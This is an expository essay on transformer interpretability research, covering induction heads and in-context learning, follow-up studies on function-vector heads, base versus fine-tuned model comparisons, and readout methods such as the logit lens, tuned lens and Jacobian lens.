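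"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 transformers. Some were small models of one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and had 200 snapshots each. Six were full-scale models of 13 million to 13 billion parameters, with 14 or 15 snapshots each. In nearly all of them, the loss early in training was less than 0.15 nats lower at token 500 than at token 50. This difference jumped to about 0.4 nats, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

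In the same window, heads with the attention pattern of an induction head appeared abruptly, and the training loss, which otherwise flattened out steadily, had a visible bump. One-layer models had neither the jump nor the bump, and they never formed induction heads. This fits the theory, because an induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer.

According to the study's contribution notes, Chris Olah first saw the bump in a two-layer model. He then had the idea of checking which per-token losses changed most across the bump, which led him to in-context learning. The group already knew the mechanism, and the comparison of losses suggested what it might be for.

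### The first paragraph of Harry Potter

To illustrate the change, Olsson and colleagues coloured the opening of the first Harry Potter novel by the difference in loss between the start and the end of the window. Most of the strongly coloured tokens repeated earlier text. " The Dursleys" occurs several times and takes four tokens, and the later snapshot predicted the last of them, "leys", much better. It did worse on the first " Mrs Potter". Both earlier cases of " Mrs" had come before " Dursley", and the later snapshot wrongly predicted another "D".

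The researchers also plotted the losses of these two tokens throughout training. One loss falls and the other rises during the window, although the average loss over all tokens shows only a small bump.

A footnote in the paper describes the passage as "a single piece of anecdata" that gives a qualitative intuition and is not systematic evidence, which is fair for one paragraph. Still, the mistake at " Mrs Potter" is more informative than the successes. The model got better at predicting "leys" and worse at " Potter", as it should if it had started to repeat whatever followed a word the last time it appeared. Memorising the novel or just getting better at English should not have made it worse at " Potter". But the colours fit any mechanism that copies what came next.

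### Ten thousand losses as one vector

For a more systematic comparison, Olsson and colleagues took 10,000 stretches of text, each 512 tokens long, and picked one token at random from each. They recorded every snapshot's loss on these same 10,000 tokens. The resulting list of 10,000 numbers is the snapshot's per-token loss vector, which describes the model by its predictions rather than its internal values.

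Because 10,000 dimensions can't be plotted, they reduced the vectors to two with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Each snapshot becomes a dot, and the dots trace a path over training. For every model with more than one layer, the path turns sharply during the window. The plot covers far more text than one paragraph, but its two axes don't correspond to named properties of the predictions, so it can only show when the predictions changed direction.

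The same vectors can also connect the change to particular heads. The researchers subtracted the loss vector at the start of the window from the one at the end and scaled the result to length one, calling it the before-and-after vector. Then they removed one head, recorded how all 10,000 losses changed, and took the dot product of those changes with the before-and-after vector.

Suppose there were three tokens instead of 10,000, and their losses changed by −2, +1 and 0 over the window. Scaled to length one, this vector is −0.89, +0.45 and 0. If removing a head changes the losses by +1.5, −0.5 and +0.2, the dot product is about −1.6. It is negative because removing the head undoes the change, making the first token harder to predict again and the second easier. Induction heads in the small models had negative dot products like this one. A difference display of a single passage can't give this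 result, because it contains no information about heads.

### Repeated random tokens

In ordinary text, a model can predict some tokens from memorised phrases or from words that tend to occur together. To rule out both, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the rarest, and repeated the sequence four times. No model can predict these tokens the first time they appear. The best possible loss on a token drawn uniformly from their 65,536-token vocabulary is about 11 nats. From the second copy on, a model that can copy from earlier in the sequence could bring the loss close to zero, and an n-gram table built from the training text would not help.

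The researchers used this text to define induction heads. At each repeated token, they measured how much of a head's attention went to whatever had followed that token earlier, then averaged the results to get a prefix-matching score. A separate copying score measured whether the head raised the logit of the token it attended to. A head that does both counts as an induction head, even if nobody has worked out how its weights produce the behaviour.

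Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model passed this test and also did more abstract tasks. One attended to the matching word in another language while the model processed a translation. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85, but its copying score was only 0.20. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. From the colon, it gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. These examples, which Olsson and colleagues call anecdotal, make it plausible that copying heads help with harder tasks, but there is no count of how often they do.

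A model that copies random tokens well can copy, but it may rely on something else in ordinary prose. A good result also doesn't identify which parts of the model do the copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in component that looks up an earlier match and copies what followed. These models repeated random sequences better than ordinary models did, but on sequences of 128 tokens they had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. A heat map of losses would look much the same for both kinds of model, dark on the first copy and pale on the second.

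### Changing the architecture and removing heads

So far the evidence for larger claims rests mostly on timing, and two things that appear together may share a cause. Olsson and colleagues point out that the bump might be when a model learns to make heads in different layers work together, which would allow induction heads to form but also many other mechanisms.

They therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. For induction, the key has to show which token came before, and normally the earlier head supplies this. In the "smeared key" models, each head $h$ could mix in the previous token's key directly:

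$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + (1-\sigma(\alpha^h))\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $k_j^h$ is the key at position $j$, $\alpha^h$ is a number the model learns in training, and $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. When $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is 1, the head works as usual, and when it is 0, the head uses only the previous token's key.

With this change, one-layer models went through the jump, which they otherwise never did, and two-layer models went through it earlier. This is better evidence than timing alone because the researchers changed the proposed cause and saw the effect change. It shows that induction is enough to produce the jump in a very small model, though other mechanisms could still contribute in a large one.

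The most direct evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations. In each, the researchers removed one head from one snapshot and measured the losses again. In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, the effect was also clear but harder to interpret, because an MLP layer may depend on several heads at once. The researchers ran no ablations on the full-scale models, where the computation required rises steeply with size.

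In the ablations, the researchers held all attention patterns fixed while they removed a head's output. An earlier head that only affects where an induction head attends would therefore seem unimportant, even though the circuit can't work without it. Removing most of the other heads *increased* the score, so a higher score can come from a worse model. The researchers suggest that the damage made some tokens harder to predict in the normal way, which left more for in-context learning to do.

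Other researchers repeated parts of the work. In a comment published with the study, Tom Lieberum reported likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, though GPT-2 seems to build some of them by a second mechanism. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a stricter test on two-layer models without MLPs. His group replaced a head's attention pattern with a simple written rule and measured how much this reversed the increase in loss caused by removing the head. The rule "attend to the previous token" reversed 99% of the increase for the first head in the circuit. For the induction head, a rule based on exact matches of one token reversed about 65%, and matching two tokens added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect on loss unexplained even in these small models.

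### How the authors graded their evidence

Olsson and colleagues graded each line of evidence separately by model size. The first six rows below show their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The last two rows show their overall grades for that claim and for a weaker one. A dash means they gave no grade.

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
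| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing heads | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| Heads with abstract behaviour | – | – | Plausibility |
| Reverse-engineered weights | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Extrapolation from small models | – | – | Analogy |
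| Overall: heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |
| Overall: heads do some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |

Rating the evidence "medium" seems generous for the large models. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" itself says that two changes happening at the same time are weaker evidence when there are only about 15 snapshots to compare. It also says that the mechanism may change even if the score stays constant. Predictions at token 50 keep improving during training, so the same gain of 0.4 nats starts from a lower loss and may need a different mechanism.

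The score was about the same for tiny models and for the one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted better at every position, but most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens. Subtracting the loss at token 50 therefore removes a difference between models that a researcher might well want to see.

### The challenge from few-shot tasks

In-context learning also, and more commonly, means learning a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should continue with "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues chose the loss-based meaning because they considered it more general, and added that the two go together on average. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether the same heads are responsible for both.

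They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output contains a compact code for the task, such as "give the capital". To find these, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts:

$$S_{FV} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head replaced}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

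The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$. It is also a difference between two predictions, but the researchers change only one head's output between the two runs, so they know where the difference came from.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score hardly overlapped, and in seven models they did not overlap at all. But the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of heads. Removing the top induction heads is therefore likely to remove some function-vector behaviour too. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse.

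In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt accuracy on few-shot tasks about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it badly, and the gap grew with model size. In models above 345 million parameters, however, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though less clearly as models grew.

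This finding is compatible with much of the 2022 study, but not with its most exciting interpretation, that induction heads explain how large models learn new tasks from a prompt. Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling the older measure "token-loss difference" to avoid the confusion. They also found that in the Pythia models, induction heads formed around training step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads formed only from about step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads started with high induction scores and later lost them. The token-loss difference could easily stay flat during such a change.

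### Training a model not to copy

Yin and Steinhardt speculate that models need induction heads as a stepping stone. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea by removing the reward for copying during training. Whenever a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair in the same context, the training loss left out the second token of the repeat. This excluded 31.7% of all tokens. The paper compared a one-billion-parameter model trained this way with a normal one.

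After 5,000 training steps, the normal model correctly predicted 93.7% of repeated random tokens, while the new model, which ignored selected tokens during training, correctly predicted 13.3%. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%. The drop therefore came from which tokens were ignored, not from the smaller amount of training signal.

On 34 tasks like the one with capitals, where the model usually can't find the answer by copying, the two models did about equally well, with average accuracies of 20.6% for the normal model and 19.5% for the other. But sometimes an example in the prompt had the same answer as the question. With such examples excluded, the normal model fell to 15.1% and the other rose to 22.1%, which shows that part of the normal model's success had come from copying.

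They then returned to the score that had started the debate. Over all tokens, the normal model's score jumped as before, while the new model's score got worse during training. When they kept only cases where copying could predict neither token 50 nor token 500, the jump disappeared from the normal model too. The sudden change seen in 2022 was therefore mostly the model learning to copy, as the coloured Harry Potter paragraph had suggested. The main results come from one training run per condition, and the new model still had some weak induction heads, so it is too early to say that models don't need them.

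Other work gives induction heads a larger role, at least on some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or phrases by meaning. With the token-by-token kind removed, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The second kind may explain some of the abstract heads reported in 2022, such as the one that followed translations.

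The choice of control also matters. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the strongest induction head from small open models and compared the effect with that of removing 24 random heads. The effect on a copying task was significant in three models but weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer next to the head often did as much damage or more, which a comparison with random heads alone would not have shown.

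*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compares three models built to run with 36 layers. One was a standard model, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran some of its layers twice. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy and raised late-token loss more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, although function-vector heads remained important. How much a model depends on induction heads therefore varies with how its developers built it.

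Their results also show that comparing models only by how much their loss falls between early and late tokens can favor the worse predictor. The looped model's loss fell more over the course of a text than the standard model's did, but it started higher and was still higher at the end.

### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

Researchers use the same kind of comparison to see what fine-tuning does. A base model has only learned to predict text, and developers train it further to answer questions, refuse some requests or reason step by step. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions token by token. The fine-tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most likely token. The base model then reads the question and answer, and the researchers check how highly it ranked each token of the answer.

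*The Imitation Game* (2026), which follows this method, calls a position unshifted if the token is also the base model's first choice, marginal if it is second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. These labels are easy to show in colour but lose a lot of information. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the base model's first choice from 0.40 to 0.99, the position still counts as unshifted, even though the log-probability has risen by 0.9 nats.

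Lin and colleagues found that the two models had the same first choice at most positions. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as transitional words and safety disclaimers, and fine-tuning changed predictions more near the beginning of an answer. They concluded that base models already have the knowledge they need to follow instructions.

A small share of shifted positions is compatible with a large change in behaviour, because the base model predicts each token from the fine-tuned model's answer up to that point. Once an answer begins "I'm sorry, but", even a base model predicts a refusal, so one shifted token can determine the next hundred unshifted ones. Repeating the comparison on answers written by the base model would show where the fine-tuned model would have diverged from them.

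Where the shifts occur is partly predictable. *Nudging* (2024) reports that base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo disagreed more often at positions where the base model gave its top token a low probability. The method steers a base model by inserting tokens from a fine-tuned model at those positions. This puts the display to practical use, but it intervenes on the text and not on the model's internal parts.

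The type of fine-tuning also affects how much a model's predictions change. *The Imitation Game* compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked answers, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the better answers among several attempts. GRPO changed the base model's predictions much less. Many of the tokens that supervised fine-tuning shifted seemed to concern content and presentation, not only reasoning.

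None of these three token comparisons led to a verified mechanism. They show where a fine-tuned model's predictions differ from its base model's, but they don't identify the heads or layers responsible. The induction study got further because the researchers already had a candidate circuit and could remove its parts.

Researchers doing "model diffing" look for candidates by comparing models' internal values instead of their output probabilities. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), training on a narrow topic leaves readable traces in the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' internal values. Another method, the crosscoder, learns a shared set of features for both models and identifies those that belong to only one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts this method to narrow fine-tuning. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026),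 in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, apply it to models with different architectures, which also requires aligning text that the two models split into tokens differently.

Jiralerspong and Bricken collect the ten examples that activate a feature most and have a language model describe them. They then test the description by asking a model to classify examples with it, and count a feature as interpretable if it scores at least 0.8. This is a better check than only reading the top ten examples, which misled people interpreting BERT's neurons. But the score only measures whether the description fits the text that activates the feature. To explain a shift in a token's probability, researchers would still have to change the feature, see whether the probability moves, and then find out which parts of the model use the feature.

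## Reading predictions from the middle layers

Training snapshots show when during training a model starts to predict a token. The logit lens tries to show at which layer, within a single run, the model's internal state starts to favour the token it will finally predict. Output probabilities can't show this because the model computes them only after the last layer, so the logit lens applies the output step to the internal state at earlier layers.

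### The logit lens

The residual stream is a vector of the same length at every layer, so the model's final step can also take it from an earlier layer. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, and let $u^{k}$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to it. In a model with $L$ layers, the real logits are

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Big(x^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u^{k}\Big)\,W_U$$

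where Norm is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens leaves out the sum:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^{\ell}) = \text{Norm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U$$

The softmax turns the result into the probabilities the model would give if the later layers added nothing. After the last layer, no later layers remain, so the lens gives the same probabilities as the model.

To make a grid, a program runs the model once, stores the vector at every layer and position, and applies the formula to each vector. Each column shows the predictions at one position across the layers, and the last layer's cell shows the model's actual prediction for the next token.

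The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, who tried it on the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each vector. The input was part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind and tended to settle on the final prediction well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", some layers ranked "oreceptor" first before the model reached the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", where the text continues with "billion", the top guess was "million" for several layers and the final prediction was a comma.

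nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 forms a "pretty good guess" somewhere in the middle and then refines it. Two facts about transformers make this plausible. A layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the meaning of each direction can stay the same from layer to layer. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one.

Some of the convergence is built into the method, though. Each row includes one more layer's contribution and the last row is the output, so the rows must eventually reach the final answer. But it is surprising that sensible tokens appear so early. As the post points out, a model could rotate the vector at every layer, compute exactly the same predictions, and produce gibberish under the lens.

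In another of the post's examples, the correct guess appears late. The text's first sentence was about one thing people mean by "plasma", and the second repeated its wording until just before the word. GPT-2 correctly predicted " plasma" there, but it became the top guess only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the first "plasma" to copy it. That record was not visible as a guess in the column where the model made the prediction.

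Even the choice of measure changed the story. nostalgebraist first compared each layer with the final output, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The input token seemed to vanish after the first layer by this measure. Two commenters suggested comparing each layer with the input instead, which made the drop much smaller, and the first "plasma" stayed highly ranked at its own position for many layers. KL divergence is not a distance, so a jump that is large when measured from one distribution need not be large when measured from another.

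### Why the reading can fail

The lens assumes that a direction in the middle of the model means the same thing as it does at the end. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this the primary limitation of such readouts. The assumption worked reasonably well for GPT-2 but not for several later models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) give an example passage for which the lens produced no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even in a variant that keeps the model's last layer. For BLOOM and the small OPT model, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

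Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias by comparing the average probability it gives each token over a whole dataset with the same average for the model's output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the outputs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and a 12-billion-parameter one differed by only 0.0068 bits. A word that stands out in a middle layer may therefore be one that gets a high probability from the lens on any text. Running the lens on unrelated passages is an easy way to check.

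Normalisation causes a different problem. Some models divide each vector by its root mean square before the output step. Suppose a vector has 100 entries, half of them 1 and half −1, so its root mean square is 1. If one entry grows to 50, the root mean square rises to about 5.1, and normalisation shrinks the other 99 entries to about a fifth of their former size. A logit difference of 5 that depends on those 99 entries falls to about 1, so the favoured token is less than 3 times as likely as the other, instead of about 150 times. Real models have a few such large entries, and in Pythia 12B two appear at layer 4. If later layers cancel them before the output, the lens gives less confident predictions from the middle layers than the same information would give at the end.

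The third problem is that a layer can hold information that the model uses but that isn't a prediction of the next token. This problem would remain even if every direction kept its meaning. In the Dursley example, a previous-token head records at "urs" that the preceding token was "D". The induction head uses this record, but the record need not raise the probability of any sensible next word at "urs". *PatchLens* (2026) warns that the lens doesn't show what the model will finally output or what it uses internally. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) argues that function vectors, the compact task codes found in few-shot prompts, are an example of information that the model uses but the lens misses, because they can steer a model although the logit lens can't decode them.

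### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to repair the first two faults by training a small translator for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_{\ell}(x^{\ell}) = \text{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

The vector $b_{\ell}$ stands in for what the missing layers add on average, which is usually not zero. The matrix $A_{\ell}$ converts the directions used at layer $\ell$ into those that the output step expects. The model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts only the translator, to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction:

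$$\min_{A_{\ell},\,b_{\ell}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens},\ell})\big]$$

Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators took less than an hour to train on one eight-GPU machine. The tuned lens's predictions were much closer to the final output than the logit lens's in models of up to 20 billion parameters, and they had far less bias.

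The tuned lens also did better than the logit lens on tasks outside its training. In one test, Pythia 12B was given multiple-choice questions, some of which included an instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. The test measured how well a standard outlier detector could identify these prompts from the layer-by-layer predictions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance. The gain was smaller on other tasks, and a detector that used a single middle layer's raw values, without a lens, did just as well on BoolQ.

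Belrose and colleagues ran a causal test of whether the tuned lens uses the same information as the model, since better predictions alone don't show this. They searched a layer for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's prediction. Then they removed the same directions from the model's residual stream, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the output. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.89. They found no direction whose removal had a large effect on the lens's prediction but little effect on the model's output.

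This is good evidence that the lens does not rely on irrelevant correlations, but I don't think it settles whether the translator adds information that the layer has not yet computed. Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and suppose that layer 10 represents only that the sentence is about the Eiffel Tower, while layer 20 looks up the city. The tower and Paris often appear together in the training text, so the translator for layer 10 can learn to map the tower's direction to the direction for Paris. The lens would then show " Paris" ten layers too early. The causal check would not detect this, because removing the tower's direction would damage both the lens's prediction and the model's.

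Belrose and colleagues trained the translator on the model's own final predictions instead of the true next tokens, so that training wouldn't reward it for learning facts the model lacks. But the translator could still learn a fact the model does know, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, and the display would then show " Paris" at too early a layer. That error matters to someone looking for a circuit, who needs to know which layer produces the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* uses a more limited translator as a compromise. It can rescale and shift each entry of the vector but not mix entries, so it can compute less on its own, though it also can't undo a rotation. If " Paris" appears at layer 10 only under the full tuned lens, it is safe to claim only that a linear map can predict " Paris" from that layer.

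### Splitting a final logit among the components

Both lenses read the running total after a layer. Direct logit attribution reads each component's own addition to that total. For two candidate tokens A and B,

$$\text{logit}_A - \text{logit}_B = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{c} v_c \cdot (w_A - w_B)$$

Here $v_c$ is the vector that component $c$ wrote at the last position, $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two tokens' columns in the unembedding matrix, and $s$ is the scale that the final normalisation used in this run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model prefers " Paris" to " Rome" by 4 after the Eiffel Tower prompt.

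| Component at the last position | Direct contribution | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original token vector | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Early MLP layer | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Late head 1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Late head 2 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Last MLP layer | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The running total matches what the logit lens would give at each stage, except for scale, because the lens normalises each layer's vector separately. The table also shows that one head accounts for most of the lead and that another reduces it.

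An MLP layer may have looked up the Eiffel Tower's city at the word "Tower", and the first late head may only have copied the result to the last position, several positions later. The head's contribution therefore doesn't show that the head stores the fact. The MLP layer wrote nothing at the last position, so its direct contribution is zero, although removing it might eliminate the head's entire 3.0. Direct logit attribution is useful for finding the last step of a circuit, but researchers have to work backwards from there with other methods.

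### English in the middle layers of Llama-2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens to test whether a model trained mostly on English uses English internally when it works in other languages. English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text and Chinese 0.13%. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, "fleur", and an opening quotation mark where the Chinese word for flower belonged. The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could read the two probabilities directly at every layer. In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

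In translation and gap-filling, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply, and Chinese overtook it only near the end. This happened in all three sizes of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For translation in the largest, which has 80 layers, the researchers distinguish three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Token energy | Favoured language |
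| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | Low | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Token energy measures how well the residual stream lines up with the directions that stand for output tokens, relative to how well those directions line up with each other. It stayed low while the top predictions were English, which means that most of the vector had nothing to do with choosing a next token at that stage. Wendler and colleagues therefore suggest that the middle layers hold concepts, and that the concept of a flower lies closer to "flower" than to "花" because Llama-2 was trained on so much English. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and then out again. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to predict the final output, in this case the Chinese word, and so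 could have erased the signal they were looking for.

The lens alone can't distinguish a concept that leans towards English from an actual English word, because either would make "flower" the top prediction. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to separate the two. They gave Llama-2 7B one prompt for translating "book" from German to Italian and another for translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last position from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. Copying any of layers 0 to 11 changed little, and the model still produced the Chinese for lemon. When they copied a layer between 12 and 16, it produced "limone", the Italian for lemon. From about layer 16 onwards, it produced "libro", the Italian for book.

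So the model's state already contained the output language at layer 12, before it contained the concept. The logit lens shows no sign of either language that early in this model, which supports the suspicion that the lens misses much of the information in the middle layers.

Dumas and colleagues then averaged the internal vectors for one concept over prompts in several languages and made the model translate the average into Chinese. If each vector had mixed the concept with its language, averaging should have made the correct word less likely. It became more likely, and the same happened in six other models or model sizes, including one with 70 billion parameters. This is strong evidence against a separate translation route for each pair of languages, but weaker evidence against English as a hub, because averaging would work just as well if the model first turned every input into something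 like English.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make a stronger case for English in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, which studies whole sentences. They had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the layers before the model produced the word. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which has the most multilingual training of the four. English equivalents appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for words like "the" or "of". These percentages share the lens's bias, and each word also has many layers in which its English equivalent could turn up.

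Schut and colleagues also ran a steering experiment that doesn't depend on the lens. They added a vector for a topic, such as animals, to the residual stream while the model wrote in a language other than English, and counted how often the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. Vectors computed from English text generally worked better than vectors computed from the language the model was writing in. This is hard to explain if the concepts are equally accessible from every language. Still, a model that is best at English may simply yield cleaner vectors from English text, even if it doesn't use English internally without steering.

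Two studies from 2026 suggest that the original picture needs revising. One of them, *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026), compares readings of the same internal states from the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a statistical model of where each language's vectors lie in the layer. The logit lens showed the most English. The other two methods favoured the languages of the task, and the gap was especially large in moderately multilingual models like Llama-3.1. None of the three methods is neutral. The tuned lens may be biased towards the final output, and the statistical model can place a vector among French vectors even if it decodes as an English word. Still, if a claim about a model's inner language holds under only one method, it partly reflects that method.

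In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) returned to patching with better controls. They found sentences that a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model translates well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the last position's vector from the good run into the bad one. To test what the vector carried, they also patched in vectors from unrelated sentences. The table gives results for the six pairs where the good run translated into English, scored by overlap with the correct English sentence.

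| Layer copied | Gain, same sentence | Gain, unrelated sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 17 | 36.1 | 31.8 |

At layer 16, a vector from any sentence switched the output to English equally well, so the vector carried a language but no content. Vectors from layer 17 also carried content, and accuracy on a reading test with four answer options rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. When the good run's target was a language other than English, that language was not settled until around layer 24 of 34. Qian and Scherrer therefore describe a sequence in which the model first defaults to English, then content appears, and then the final language is set. They report the same order in a Qwen and a Llama model.

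All the good runs in the table had prompts that asked for English, so the jump at layer 16 could partly reflect a copied instruction. A default to English is still plausible because the switch to other languages comes late. This late switch seems to conflict with the Llama-2 result, where Italian was fixed before the concept was. However, one study used single words and the other used sentences, and Dumas and colleagues mention work on factual questions that found the opposite order to theirs. Whether the language or the concept is fixed first probably depends on the task and the model.

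*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of newer models' written reasoning and found that Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking. The paper describes this evidence as suggestive, not causal.

On balance, the evidence supports the interpretation that Wendler and colleagues proposed better than the slogan that models think in English. Patching shows that a model can represent a concept separately from the output language, and steering suggests that these concepts are biased towards English in models trained mostly on it. Nobody has shown that a model needs the word "flower" to translate "fleur" into "花".

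### A readout based on effects

The most ambitious recent readout is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also puts a matrix between the middle layer and the output step, but nobody trains that matrix to match predictions. It records how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the final layer on average:

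$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(x^{\ell}) = \text{Norm}(J_{\ell}\,x^{\ell})\,W_U$$

Each entry of $J_{\ell}$ is the average rate at which one number in the final residual stream changes when one number at layer $\ell$ changes. The average is over 1,000 prompts, positions $t$, and the same and all later positions $t'$. A token therefore ranks high if the layer's content tends to make the model produce it, now or later, across many contexts. If $J_{\ell}$ is set to the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens.

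In one example, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top tokens went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" over successive layers, and changed to "edly", the rest of the word, only in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to show the upcoming output too early in such cases, as expected from its training. The logit lens shows much of the same content as the Jacobian lens but less reliably, particularly in earlier layers.

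They also tested whether what the lens reads affects the model's answer. They asked the model to think of a sport and found "Soccer" in the lens just before it answered. When they swapped the lens's directions for soccer and rugby, the model answered "Rugby". The method partly guarantees a result like this, because it picks directions by their effect on words.

A fairer test used vectors for whole concepts that the researchers obtained without the lens. They split each vector into a part that a few Jacobian-lens directions can express and a remainder, then scaled both to the same size. Swapping the expressible part put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, even though the expressible part made up only 6 to 7% of the original vector's variance. The lens therefore seems to find the part of a concept that the model can readily put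 into words.

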